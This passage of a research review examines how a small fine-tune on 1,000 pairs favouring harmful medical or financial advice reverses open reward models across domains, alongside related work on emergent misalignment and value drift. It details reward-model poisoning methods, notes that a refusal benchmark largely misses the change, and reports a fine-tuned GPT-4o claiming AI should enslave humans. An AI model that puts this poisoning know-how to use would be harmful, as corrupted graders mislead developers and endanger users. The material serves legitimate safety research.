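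Within those limits, the tendencies that Christian and colleagues found persist, and anyone with the word lists can see them in the scores. A masked preference would be more likely to turn up in the two models trained on 106,000 preference pairs, where the gap had largely closed. Further training on unrelated data might reopen the gap, which would mean that the preference data had only masked the older tendencies. The study did not include that test, so it is unknown whether the preference data masked those tendencies or overrode them.

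## One thousand harmful pairs that reverse a leading reward model

The difference between Llama and Gemma persisted through training on tens of thousands of preference pairs, but nobody had chosen those pairs to change it. Puri and Prakash tested a small fine-tune in which every pair contradicts something the reward model already prefers. They trained two of the best open reward models, each on 1,000 pairs that labelled harmful advice as the better response. The advice was all medical in one version and all financial in the other. Afterwards the models preferred harmful advice in nearly every domain, including the seven that the training had not covered.

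Researchers had already found a similar effect in language models. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. On a set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model then gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as offering illegal advice or asserting that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did. Models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had explicitly requested, did not behave this way either. Betley and colleagues call this spread of misalignment from narrow harmful training to unrelated domains emergent misalignment.

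*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines it more strictly. Both the prompt and the harmful content must lie outside the training domain, and the change must not be just a loss of ability. A model that learns to give bad medical advice and then gives more of it doesn't qualify, and neither does one that has become confused. Applying this definition to a reward model means scoring the other domains separately and checking that the model can still tell good answers from bad on ordinary tasks.

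### The pairs

Both reward models come from the series described in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). One is built on Llama-3.1-8B and the other on Qwen3-8B. Human annotators verified a first batch of preference labels, using search engines to check factual claims. Language models extended these judgments to about a million pairs, and an automatic filter then selected from tens of millions more. Both models were trained on 26 million pairs, 26,000 times as many as in the later fine-tune.

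In a typical medical training pair, a parent writes that a two-year-old with a fever has just had a first seizure and now seems fine. Both responses recognise a likely febrile seizure. The sound response says a doctor should see the child that day to rule out causes such as meningitis. The harmful response says there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department, and the fine-tuning data labels it as the better one.

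The researchers tried to make the harmful and sound responses differ only in the substance of their advice. The user never states a plan or belief, so the reward model can't learn to prefer the harmful response for agreeing with the user. Half of the harmful responses recommend a dangerous action and half discourage a necessary one, so the model can't fit the data with a simple rule such as "reward caution less". The harmful and sound responses are also similar in length and hedging. The harmful medical responses average 221 tokens and the sound ones 235.

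The control fine-tune used 1,000 medical pairs in which both responses were sound and the politer one was labelled as preferred. The original Llama reward model scored the politer response higher in 40% of pairs, which is close to chance. Domingues and colleagues build their controls for language models by keeping the harmful set's prompts and replacing the answers with good ones. The equivalent for a reward model would be to swap the labels back so that the sound responses were preferred. But the original Llama model scored sound advice above harmful advice by an average of 37 points on the test pairs, and at that margin the Bradley–Terry weighting factor is about 10⁻¹⁶, so such pairs would barely train it.

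For the main test, Anthropic's Claude wrote 799 pairs of sound and harmful advice, about 100 in each of eight domains. A different model had written the training pairs, so a reward model could not succeed by recognising their style. However, both sets use the same method for constructing prompts, and in both the harm is plausible bad advice.

### Results by domain

Before fine-tuning, the Qwen model scored the sound response higher in all 799 pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each fine-tuned model scored the harmful response higher.

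| Domain | Llama, medical training | Llama, financial training | Qwen, medical training | Qwen, financial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career | 86 | 98 | 91 | 98 |
| Financial | 83 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Home and DIY safety | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| Legal | 97 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| Medical | 99 | 97 | 100 | 99 |
| Relationships | 55 | 90 | 69 | 90 |
| Sports | 95 | 98 | 99 | 95 |
| Technology and security | 86 | 98 | 85 | 89 |
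| All pairs | 87.6 | 97.6 | 91.5 | 95.7 |

The domain figures for the Llama model with financial training average 97.6%, but Puri and Prakash print a total of 95.5% beside the same figures in their comparison of reward models with language models. That total and their 94.9% for the seven held-out domains are both 17 pairs lower than the rows imply. They don't explain the difference, and the totals and rows may come from different runs. The table uses 97.6% because readers can recompute it from the rows. The conclusion is the same with either figure.

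Preferences about relationship advice reversed least, especially after medical training. For Qwen, where margins by domain are available, relationships and technology had the largest margins in favour of sound advice before the fine-tune, and these two domains also reversed least under both kinds of training. A larger starting margin may therefore protect slightly against reversal.

The reversal does not depend on LoRA. When the researchers trained all the weights of the Llama model on the medical pairs, it scored the harmful advice higher in 92.6% of the test pairs. They also repeated one fine-tune with 1,500 pairs and got the same reversal. Almost every other configuration was run once, with 1,000 pairs, so the smallest number of pairs that would reverse these models is unknown.

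### Questions that do not ask for advice

The reversal was much weaker on a second test, which used 100 pairs for each of the eight questions from the original work on emergent misalignment. The questions include what the model would do as ruler of the world and which historical figures it would invite to dinner. The Llama model preferred the harmful response in 16.9% of pairs after medical training and 36.9% after financial training. For Qwen, the figures were 23.7% and 51.0%.

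The rates behind these averages vary widely by question. After medical training, Qwen preferred the harmful response in 97% of pairs about a user who is fed up with her husband, 41% of those about making a quick buck, and 3% of those about historical figures. The first two are requests for advice, like the training prompts.

Language models behave the same way. Betley and colleagues found more misalignment when a question resembled the training data in format. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured the resemblance inside the original model, before any harmful training, by comparing its internal state for each test prompt with its average state for the training prompts. The further a prompt was from that average, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model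 and dataset. Keeping the content the same but rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, cut misalignment by about half on average.

In all eight domains of the main test, an ordinary person asks what to do. The held-out domains cover new subjects in the same format, so a nearly complete reversal there does not mean that the reward model now prefers harmful responses in every kind of conversation.

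On the second test, medical training also cut Qwen's average margin in favour of the sound response, from 15.6 to 0.7. The politeness control reduced it only to 5.7, so the harmful labels account for most of the remaining loss. Qwen still scores the sound response slightly higher on most of these questions.

### Five points on RewardBench 2

A reward model that prefers dangerous advice might simply be broken. To check, Puri and Prakash ran the altered models on RewardBench 2.

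| Percentage score | Llama, original | Llama, financial | Llama, medical | Qwen, original | Qwen, financial | Qwen, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.4 | 77.8 | 76.7 | 80.1 | 76.1 | 75.1 |
| Precise instructions | 65.3 | 55.6 | 53.4 | 49.4 | 44.1 | 44.4 |
| Mathematics | 78.1 | 72.1 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 76.8 | 75.4 |
| Safety | 96.3 | 89.8 | 85.3 | 94.0 | 82.2 | 81.8 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 97.6 | 97.2 | 96.4 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
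| Ties | 80.5 | 81.3 | 83.1 | 72.2 | 72.9 | 73.2 |
| Overall | 83.8 | 79.0 | 78.5 | 77.9 | 74.8 | 74.4 |

Both altered Llama models still beat the unaltered Qwen model overall. Their scores on following precise instructions, a skill unrelated to harm, fell by about ten points or more, so they have lost some general ability. But that loss is far too small to explain why their preferences went from almost always sound to almost always harmful.

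The safety scores are more surprising, because the altered models still score between 82% and 90%, far above chance. Malik and colleagues designed this part of the benchmark to test whether a reward model correctly favours refusing or complying with requests in sensitive areas. The fine-tune instead taught a preference for careless answers to innocent questions. Similarly, the language models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests while giving malicious answers to harmless ones. The reward models evidently learned something narrower than "harm is good", and a benchmark of refusals would mostly fail to detect it.

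### The language models underneath

The researchers also trained the underlying language models on the same 1,000 pairs, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and DPO. SFT trains the model to write the chosen response and ignores the rejected one, while DPO uses both. The researchers counted a language model as preferring the harmful response if it gave that response the higher probability, adjusted for length. Each cell below gives the percentage after medical and after financial training.

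| Model | Language model before training | SFT | DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.8 | 54.2 / 56.1 | 66.8 / 71.2 | 87.6 / 97.6 |
| Qwen | 22.5 | 46.3 / 47.4 | 30.0 / 30.9 | 91.5 / 95.7 |

Puri and Prakash conclude from this that reward models are more vulnerable to reversal than the language models they come from. The gap is striking because the reward models started further from reversal, at or near zero, while the language models started at almost a quarter.

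The two measures are not equivalent, though. A score is what a reward model is for, while nobody asks a language model to compare the probabilities of two finished responses, as the researchers themselves point out. The comparison is also hard on DPO. If π₀ is the original language model and π the trained one, DPO tries to raise

log [π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − log [π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)]

Suppose the original model makes the sound response a million times likelier than the harmful one, and DPO reduces this to ten times. The expression is then log 100,000, or about 11.5, in favour of the harmful response. The training has worked by DPO's standard, but the table would still count the pair as a preference for sound advice. The results therefore show that the reward models' outputs reverse more completely, but not that the language models learned less from the data.

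### Compression and rotation

The reversal happens in the internal state at the last token, from which the scalar head computes the score. In the original Llama reward model, the states for the sound and harmful responses to the same prompt were 27.6 degrees apart on average. After fine-tuning, the angle was 3.6 degrees with medical training and 4.0 with either financial training or the politeness control. Puri and Prakash call this compression. In Qwen, the angle fell from 31.3 degrees to between 8 and 12.

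The compression occurs mostly at that last token. Averaging the states over all the tokens of a response gives a much smaller change, with the angle in Llama falling only from 28.9 degrees to between 22 and 24. The network still distinguishes sound from harmful advice while it processes the text, but much less of that distinction remains at the last token, where the score is read.

Which of the two states scores higher depends on their angles to the scalar head, not on the angle between them. The fine-tune could have changed all of the head but turned it by less than half a degree, and the lengths of the states changed little too. The score therefore changed because the states turned, as the following figures for Llama show. The average scores come from multiplying the published lengths and cosines. For sound advice in the original model, for example, 145.2 × 0.992 × 0.209 = 30.1.

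| Llama reward model | Angle to head, sound | Angle to head, harmful | Average score, sound | Average score, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.9° | 92.8° | 30.1 | −7.0 |
| Politeness control | 89.9° | 91.1° | 0.1 | −2.9 |
| Medical training | 90.0° | 89.0° | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| Financial training | 90.3° | 88.9° | −0.8 | 2.8 |

In all three fine-tunes, the largest change is that sound advice loses about 30 points and ends up near zero, almost perpendicular to the head. The fine-tunes differ on harmful advice, which stays on the negative side after training on politeness (the control) but moves about two degrees further, to the positive side, after training on harm. Sound and harmful advice are then so close together that two degrees is enough to reverse their order.

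*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* also reports measurements taken after ten of the 63 updates. The difference between the two angles to the head had already shrunk by 70% in Llama and 60% in Qwen, but sound advice still led. The Llama model with medical training scored the harmful response higher in 8.1% of pairs, and its average margin in favour of sound advice was 8.3.

In the harmful runs, however, this order was almost inevitable. A margin that goes from 37 points for sound advice to 3 points for harmful advice has to shrink before it changes sign. Training then does little to enlarge it again, because the Bradley–Terry weighting factor is only 0.07 at a margin of 2.6 in the direction of the labels. The control is better evidence that compression is a separate process, because it compressed even though it had no reversal to make.

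### What the politeness control lost

The control's average margin in favour of sound advice fell from 37.06 to 2.98. The control preferred the harmful response in 9.5% of pairs, although none of its training pairs contained harmful advice.

The margins had a standard deviation of 2.26, so their average lay 2.98 / 2.26 = 1.32 standard deviations above zero. If the margins follow a normal distribution, about 9.4% of them fall below zero. The control's errors on about a tenth of pairs can therefore be explained by the fall in its average margin and the ordinary variation between pairs, without a separate shift toward harm on those pairs.

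Multiplying every score by 12.4 would restore the average margin to 37, but it would also raise the standard deviation from 2.26 to 28, leaving the ratio of the two at 1.32. The same 9.5% of pairs would be ranked wrongly, by larger amounts. Rescaling, including the kind built into GRPO, can't repair the ranking.

The figures for Qwen show how much separation was really lost.

| Model | Average margin for sound advice | Standard deviation | Ratio | Errors predicted | Errors observed |
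|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 20.74 | 7.39 | 2.81 | 0.2% | 0% |
| Qwen, politeness control | 3.11 | 2.21 | 1.41 | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Llama, politeness control | 2.98 | 2.26 | 1.32 | 9.4% | 9.5% |
| Llama, control with all weights trained | 1.41 | 1.64 | 0.86 | 19.5% | 19.4% |

In Qwen, the average margin shrank by a factor of 6.7, but the standard deviation shrank by a factor of only 3.3. If both had shrunk by the same factor, the compressed model would have ranked the pairs as well as the original. The last row is the most worrying for practice. After all its weights were trained on politeness, the Llama model scored the harmful response higher in 40% of the medical test pairs, even though it had been trained on 1,000 examples of sound medical advice.

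The models may have learned part of this from the control data, where the politer responses were 29% longer than the others, contained 37% more hedging words and were often less specific. In the main test, the harmful responses contain more hedging words, 3.4 on average against 2.6 in the sound responses. The correlation between the Llama model's margins and the difference in hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26 after the control fine-tune, so Puri and Prakash suggest hedging as a possible source of the errors. On the eight open-ended questions, the sound responses contain more hedging and the Qwen control made slightly fewer errors than the original (0.6% against 1.1%), which fits this explanation. But the harmful responses to those questions are also more blatant, and that alone may explain the lower error rate.

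The compression itself may owe something to a training option. Because the Bradley–Terry loss fixes only differences between scores, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, added a penalty that pulls the two scores of each pair towards a sum of zero:

η · (r(chosen) + r(rejected))²

They needed a common zero point to combine the scores of several reward models. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used training library, includes the same penalty. It is off by default, and the manual's example sets η to 0.01. Puri and Prakash also set η to 0.01 in their fine-tunes, whereas Liu and colleagues had trained the original models with the Bradley–Terry loss alone.

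Sound advice scores about 30 in the original Llama model. If the control's training responses scored about the same, each pair began with a penalty of 0.01 × (30 + 30)² = 36, while the Bradley–Terry loss for two nearly equal scores is about 0.7. Early in training, the control would then have learned mainly to lower the scores of sound responses to zero, where they ended up. Lowering every score by 30 would satisfy the penalty without shrinking the margins, but the scalar head has no constant term that could produce such a shift. Turning all the states until they are nearly perpendicular to the head is an easy alternative, and it does shrink the margins.

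This is a conjecture from the published numbers. A politeness control without the penalty would test it, but Puri and Prakash don't report one. Until someone runs that control, their finding that compression occurs regardless of the content of the training data applies only to fine-tunes that use this penalty.

### Why the reversal is general

To fit the medical pairs, the reward model only had to change how it ranked medical advice. Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied the same puzzle in language models in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). As Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues summarise it in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), training produces general misalignment much more easily than misalignment in one domain because the general solution is more efficient and more stable. An efficient solution fits the training data with a small change to the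 model, and a stable one still fits when the weights shift a little.

This could happen in a reward model if its internal states contain a feature that harmful advice on any subject has in common. Giving that feature a positive effect on the score would fit all 1,000 medical pairs at once. The narrow solution would have to raise the score for the feature in medical text and keep lowering it elsewhere, which takes a more complicated change. The training data don't favor the narrow solution, since they contain no legal or financial pairs on which the general solution would be wrong.

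Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by training a Qwen language model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules. No schedule produced clearly less misalignment outside financial advice at a similar or lower training loss. They varied only the schedule, so a method that directly penalises the general solution might still find a narrower one.

Li and colleagues doubt that a single feature for harm explains all of this transfer. In one language model, the direction that separates misaligned from normal behaviour was similar after medical and financial training, with an average cosine of 0.77, but the cosine between medical and insecure-code training was −0.04. On this view, bad medical advice generalises to bad financial advice because the model represents the two similarly, and it need not generalise to anything the model represents differently. The reward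 model results fit both accounts. Transfer was broad between subjects on which people seek advice and weak beyond them, but nobody has fine-tuned a reward model to prefer insecure code and then tested it on medical advice.

Language models don't always generalise this way. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only two of twelve open models, and it occurred mainly in models with more than 200 billion weights. The reward models reversed with only eight billion weights. The difference may come from the test, because a language model can move towards harmful responses without writing one, while a reward model has to rank the two it receives. The same study found that most language models learned the training task before they became misaligned, so stopping early avoided the problem. After ten updates, the reward models had learned neither the training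 task nor a general preference for harmful advice. Llama preferred harmful advice in 24% of medical pairs and 13% of legal ones after medical training, and in 3% of financial pairs and 9% of legal ones after financial training. Any point at which a reward model has learned the narrow task but not the general preference must come later.

### Whether the old preference can return

After the fine-tune on 1,000 harmful pairs, the model's preference for sound advice vanished on advice questions but survived weakly on most open-ended ones. Puri and Prakash ended their experiment there, and nobody else has tried to restore the preference where it vanished. The results therefore don't establish that the 1,000 pairs overrode what the model had learned from 26 million others.

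Two experiments would help show whether the reversed model still stores its old preference for sound advice. One would train it on unrelated pairs and measure its ranking of advice again. The other would train it on a few dozen pairs that favour sound advice in one domain and test it on the other seven. If the reversed model recovers the preference much faster than a control model learns it for the first time, some of the old preference was probably still stored.

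Compressed score margins make either result easy to misread. The reversed Llama model favours harmful advice by only about three points, so any training that shifts scores a little could restore the original order by accident. A convincing return to the original preferences would also restore the pattern of margins, with large margins wherever the original model had them.

In language models, a little further training often undoes the damage. Betley and colleagues cite evidence that a smaller number of benign examples markedly reduces misalignment, even when they cover a narrow task in another domain. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution in *An Emergent Mirage*, where they trained a Qwen language model on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. The good advice appeared to realign the model within 40 examples, and the second round of bad advice had little effect.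 Then they noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and the model could become misaligned a second time. Reward models are also sensitive to length. In the original Llama model, margins already correlated with the difference in length (0.34), so a recovery experiment would need to match lengths too.

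The effect on a chatbot is also untested. Puri and Prakash worry that someone could publish an altered reward model and that developers would unknowingly train on it, but they did not train a language model against theirs. Indirect evidence suggests that this would do harm. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on narrow tasks makes language models broadly misaligned when the grader rewards incorrect answers, and the reversed reward models are graders of that kind. The size of their effect may depend on the training algorithm. A preference of three points is weak compared with a fixed penalty for moving away from the starting model, but GRPO's rescaling would restore its full strength.

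## Why some preference data moves values and most does not

The 1,000 harmful pairs all contrasted good advice with bad, whereas most of the general pairs, which left the difference between Llama and Gemma in place, probably didn't contrast one value with another. The best measurements of how much such contrasts matter come from studies of language models.

### Stances on 550 questions

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 language models through training. They started with PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts written by people in 75 countries, sorted the prompts by topic and dropped the purely factual ones. From the rest they took 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty.

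The researchers saved a copy of the model every few hundred training steps and had it answer each question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. The model's stance on a topic is the average of each of these probabilities across its answers on that topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

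Drift magnitude is the change in one of the three numbers over a stage of training. If support for immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the drift magnitude is +0.15. Drift time is the fraction of the stage's steps that pass before the number comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value. A drift time of 0.1 means the change was essentially complete after a tenth of the stage.

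Supervised fine-tuning came first, and it changed stances quickly. On WildChat, a set of real conversations with an OpenAI chatbot, the three-billion-parameter Llama's probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. On Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, the same model's probability of a neutral answer rose by only 0.01, but its probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. Both changes match the stances in the training data, although neither dataset was built to teach opinions. Of the WildChat conversations related to the test questions, 72% were neutral, mostly because the chatbot had refused to take a position. Of the related Alpaca examples, 67% supported the topic.

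### Ordinary preference data

The researchers then trained the models on preference pairs with PPO, DPO or simple preference optimisation (SimPO). SimPO, a relative of DPO, trains the model to give the chosen response a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one, by a fixed margin. The table gives the drift magnitudes after training on UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 pairs.

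| Topic | Method | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | PPO | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.01 |
| Abortion | DPO | +0.07 | −0.13 | +0.06 |
| Abortion | SimPO | +0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | PPO | +0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | DPO | +0.02 | −0.12 | +0.10 |
| Immigration | SimPO | +0.18 | −0.17 | −0.01 |
| Climate action | PPO | +0.20 | −0.18 | −0.01 |
| Climate action | DPO | +0.01 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
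| Climate action | SimPO | +0.27 | −0.24 | −0.03 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these drifts as minimal, which is fair for abortion but understates the change for climate action, where SimPO shifted about a quarter of the probability from neutral to support. Most of the drifts are small, though, and nearly all of the changes were complete within the first 42% of training.

To explain this, the researchers measured the value gap in the preference data. GPT-4o rated the stance of each response as three probabilities, for support, neutral and oppose. The gap is the straight-line distance between the chosen response's probabilities and the rejected one's. For example, if the chosen response scores (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the rejected one scores (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the gap is 0.14. The maximum is 1.41, for full support against full opposition. In both UltraFeedback and Anthropic's helpfulness and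 harmlessness data, most pairs had a very small gap, and the responses differed mainly in length, tone or style.

### Pairs that disagree about values

If stances hardly moved because the gap was small, pairs with a wide gap should move them. Bhatia and colleagues had a large Qwen model write two responses to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a given value and one opposing it. They trained on these pairs twice, first with the supporting response labelled as preferred and then with the labels swapped. The table shows how much the probability of the favoured stance changed in the Llama model that had first been trained on WildChat.

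| Topic | Stance the labels favour | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Climate action | Support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate action | Oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |

With DPO, the model lost almost all of its neutrality on abortion and moved toward whichever side the labels favored. The researchers call this overriding the earlier values, but they didn't test whether the neutral stance could return, so it might only be masked.

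The researchers conclude that DPO amplifies a stance the model already leans towards and only partly instils one it leans against. The results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model fit this conclusion: its support for immigration rose by 0.56 under one labelling, while its opposition rose by only 0.16 under the other. The Llama results fit less well, since opposition to abortion and to climate action rose more than support did.

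The differences between the algorithms are also hard to interpret, because Bhatia and colleagues ran DPO at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and PPO and SimPO at a twentieth of that. They attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for moving away from the starting model, and SimPO's to its fixed margin, beyond which a pair has little further influence. They varied the penalty and the margin in further tests, but the comparison between algorithms still doesn't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the learning rate. PPO also doesn't always preserve stances. In the Llama model first trained on Alpaca, it raised opposition to immigration by 0.37, while DPO raised it by 0.26.

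That PPO result is also the study's closest evidence about reward models. The researchers trained a reward model on the same pairs before PPO, but they don't report what it preferred. The language model could hardly have moved so far towards opposition unless the reward model scored opposing answers higher. One pass over 9,453 pairs in batches of 128 takes about 74 updates, so pairs with a wide value gap can probably shape a reward model quickly. This is an inference from the language model's behaviour, and it applies to a reward model in its first preference training, not one that has already been trained.

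A small gap can also add up over enough pairs. With SimPO, UltraFeedback raised support for climate action by 0.27, slightly more than the synthetic pairs written to raise it (0.24). UltraFeedback has more than six times as many pairs as the synthetic set.

### What training can change when the features are fixed

The simplest explanation for the value gap's effect comes from a reward model whose internal states stay fixed, so that training changes only the scalar head w. For one preference pair, let d be the state of the chosen response minus the state of the rejected one. The margin is w · d, the Bradley–Terry loss is −log σ(w · d), and a step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the head to

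w + η (1 − σ(w · d)) d

The factor in front of d is always positive, so each step adds some amount of d to the head. After any number of steps on n pairs,

w(end) = w(start) + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₙdₙ

where every c is zero or positive. The change in the head therefore lies in the span of the differences, the set of all vectors that one can build by scaling and adding them. Now take a test pair about some value, whose states differ by δ. Its margin changes by

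c₁(d₁ · δ) + c₂(d₂ · δ) + … + cₙ(dₙ · δ)

If δ is perpendicular to every difference in the training data, each term is zero and the margin cannot change, however long training lasts. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) derives the one-step version of this result for the score of a single unseen response.

Suppose a reward model has only two features, brevity and frankness, and its head is (−1, 2). The model mildly prefers long responses and strongly prefers frank ones. A company trains it to prefer short summaries, using a learning rate of 1 and pairs whose feature difference is (1, 0), so the two responses in each pair are equally frank. The first margin is −1, the weighting factor is 0.73, and the head becomes (−0.27, 2). After three steps the model prefers short responses, and its preference for frankness has not changed.

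In practice, short summaries might also leave out criticism, which would make them less frank. The difference is then (1, −0.5), so some of the training also affects frankness.

| Steps | Brevity, unrelated | Frankness, unrelated | Brevity, correlated | Frankness, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | −0.27 | 2.00 | −0.12 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 2.00 | 0.59 | 1.20 |
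| 3 | 0.72 | 2.00 | 1.09 | 0.95 |

In the correlated case, three training steps halve the model's preference for frankness, which the company never meant to change. The preference turns negative at step 19. By then the model already ranks the training pairs correctly by a margin of about 3, so stopping earlier would have prevented the reversal without reducing accuracy on the training task.

A preference can lose influence even when fine-tuning leaves its weight unchanged. In the unrelated case, the weight on brevity keeps growing and passes 2 at the tenth step. From then on, the model scores a short flattering response above a long frank one if they differ by one unit on each feature. A test with pairs matched for length would still show the preference for frankness at full strength.

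With real data, exact protection is unlikely. The states in an eight-billion-weight Llama reward model have 4,096 dimensions, and 77,000 varied differences could easily span all of them. The effect on a value then depends on the size and sign of the sum. A value moves if the chosen responses consistently lie on one side of it, and hardly moves if the gaps are tiny or cancel out. Bhatia and colleagues' measure of the gap has no sign, so it can't detect cancellation. A dataset whose labels favoured support in half the pairs and opposition in the other half would have a wide value gap but little overall direction.

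### Where the argument stops

Real fine-tunes change a model's internal states as well as its scalar head, and the change in states caused nearly all of the reversal in the Skywork models. In the original Llama reward model that Puri and Prakash fine-tuned, the states for sound and harmful advice are about 70 units apart. The scalar head turned by less than half a degree, which could change the margin by at most about 0.6 points, out of a total change of nearly 40.

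When all the weights are trained, a similar formula holds for one small step, but with a different vector in place of d. The new vector lists how much the pair's margin would change with each weight in the network. Two pairs about unrelated matters pass through the same layers, so their vectors can overlap far more easily. The vectors also change during training. Razin and colleagues note that the extra terms depend on the network's architecture and are hard to interpret. Their experiments, which trained all the weights, still matched the predictions of the fixed-feature analysis.

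The argument doesn't hold under some common training options, even when the features are fixed. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales each coordinate separately, which can push the head out of the span. The penalty that Puri and Prakash used to keep scores near zero pushes the head along the sum of the two states instead of their difference. Training on their politeness control removed most of the margin by which the model preferred sound advice, although the training pairs had almost no value gap on harm. A small value gap therefore makes a reversal less likely, but the preference can still weaken.

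One of Razin and colleagues' experiments also bears on how far results from DPO apply to reward models with a scalar head. They trained models to prefer agreement over disagreement with statements from a set of persona questions, using only four wordings of each, then tested them on paraphrases. Reward models with a scalar head ranked all the paraphrases correctly. Language models trained on the same pairs with the DPO form of reward ranked about 2% of them correctly, although they were perfect on the original wordings. The models had at most 1.5 billion weights and the task was artificial, but the result suggests that a value gap could spread further in a scalar reward model than in Bhatia and colleagues' DPO runs.

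### A format bias from 100 pairs

*From Lists to Emojis* (2025) provides direct evidence from reward models that a few consistent pairs can outweigh a large dataset on the one point they address. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues took 71,600 preference pairs from UltraFeedback and removed every response with a bulleted list or bold text. They then added a small number of pairs in which the two responses were identical except that the preferred one had the formatting. In the derivation's terms, each added pair differs in one feature, always in the same direction. They trained a new reward model from an eight-billion-weight Llama on each mixture and tested it on 200 pairs of the same kind.

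| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Approximate number | Prefers the list | Prefers bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 51% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 100 | 71.5% | 61% |
| 0.35% | 250 | 74% | 66% |
| 0.70% | 500 | 77.5% | 88% |
| 1.40% | 1,000 | 79.5% | Not reported |

For lists, most of the effect came from the first 100 pairs. The other 71,600 did not counteract it because, after filtering, none of them compared a list with plain text. Training on these pairs also left a slight preference for bold text that did not come from any of them and may have come from the underlying language model. Language models trained against the biased reward models then used more lists and bold text.

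A preference for bulleted lists is more about formatting than values, and a reward model may learn it more easily than a preference about honesty. Zhang and colleagues also mixed the biased pairs into the reward model's first preference training. A finished reward model that already strongly preferred plain text might need more of these pairs before it favored lists.

### Preferences that a reward model does not learn

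The opposite failure is also common, and a reward model can still rank many of its training pairs against their labels after training. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti et al., 2025) compared two small public reward models from the OpenAssistant project, each with 435 million weights. One was trained on three datasets about tasks such as summarising, and the other on those three plus Anthropic's 160,800 pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness.

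GPT-4 Turbo labeled every response for 19 features. The feature imprint is the estimated number of points a feature adds to a model's score when the other features are held constant. The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the first model and 2.09 in the second, so the added data coincided with a shift from penalizing harmlessness to rewarding it. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

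The second model still scored the human-preferred response higher in only 74% of the Anthropic pairs, compared with 57% for the first. Revel and colleagues call the remaining 26% alignment resistance. In 18% of all pairs, neither model scored the human-preferred response higher, and in 8% only the first did.

Much of the "resistance" to the new data may come from noise in the labels rather than from old preferences. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two responses in 73% of the pairs. Where it did find a difference, it agreed with the human label in 86% of the pairs where both reward models also agreed with that label, but in only 34% of the pairs where both disagreed with it. By GPT-4 Turbo's judgments, only about 43,000 of the 160,800 pairs differed on the two values they were meant to teach, and some of those may have been mislabeled.

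### Whether persistence and easy reversal are compatible

The value gap can reconcile the two results on reward models if the general pairs that Christian and colleagues used rarely set agency against communion. When the features are fixed and the weighting factors are equal, 1,000 pairs push a preference as hard as 100,000 pairs whose average gap is a hundredth as large. That would also explain why the difference between Llama and Gemma largely closed at around 100,000 pairs.

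But nobody has measured how much the chosen and rejected responses in those general datasets differ on agency and communion. Bhatia and colleagues measured this kind of difference in other datasets, on political and social topics, and tracked its effects in language models. The two reward model studies also differ in other ways. One examines new scalar heads and an inherited tendency, while the other examines finished models and a preference that was probably learned.

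A direct test would fine-tune the Llama and Gemma reward models on 1,000 pairs that consistently favour communion over agency, and separately on 1,000 pairs with the same prompts but no such contrast. If only the first set changed the word rankings, the contrast in values within pairs would explain both results. If neither did, inherited tendencies would be harder to change than learned ones, and we could infer little about them from how easily a preference about advice can be reversed.

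## What training on one kind of preference does to judgments of other kinds

Representation drift is the change in a model's internal states for the same text during fine-tuning. In a reward model, this drift can change any score, including scores on subjects that the training pairs don't cover. The compression that Puri and Prakash measured at the last token is one form of drift.

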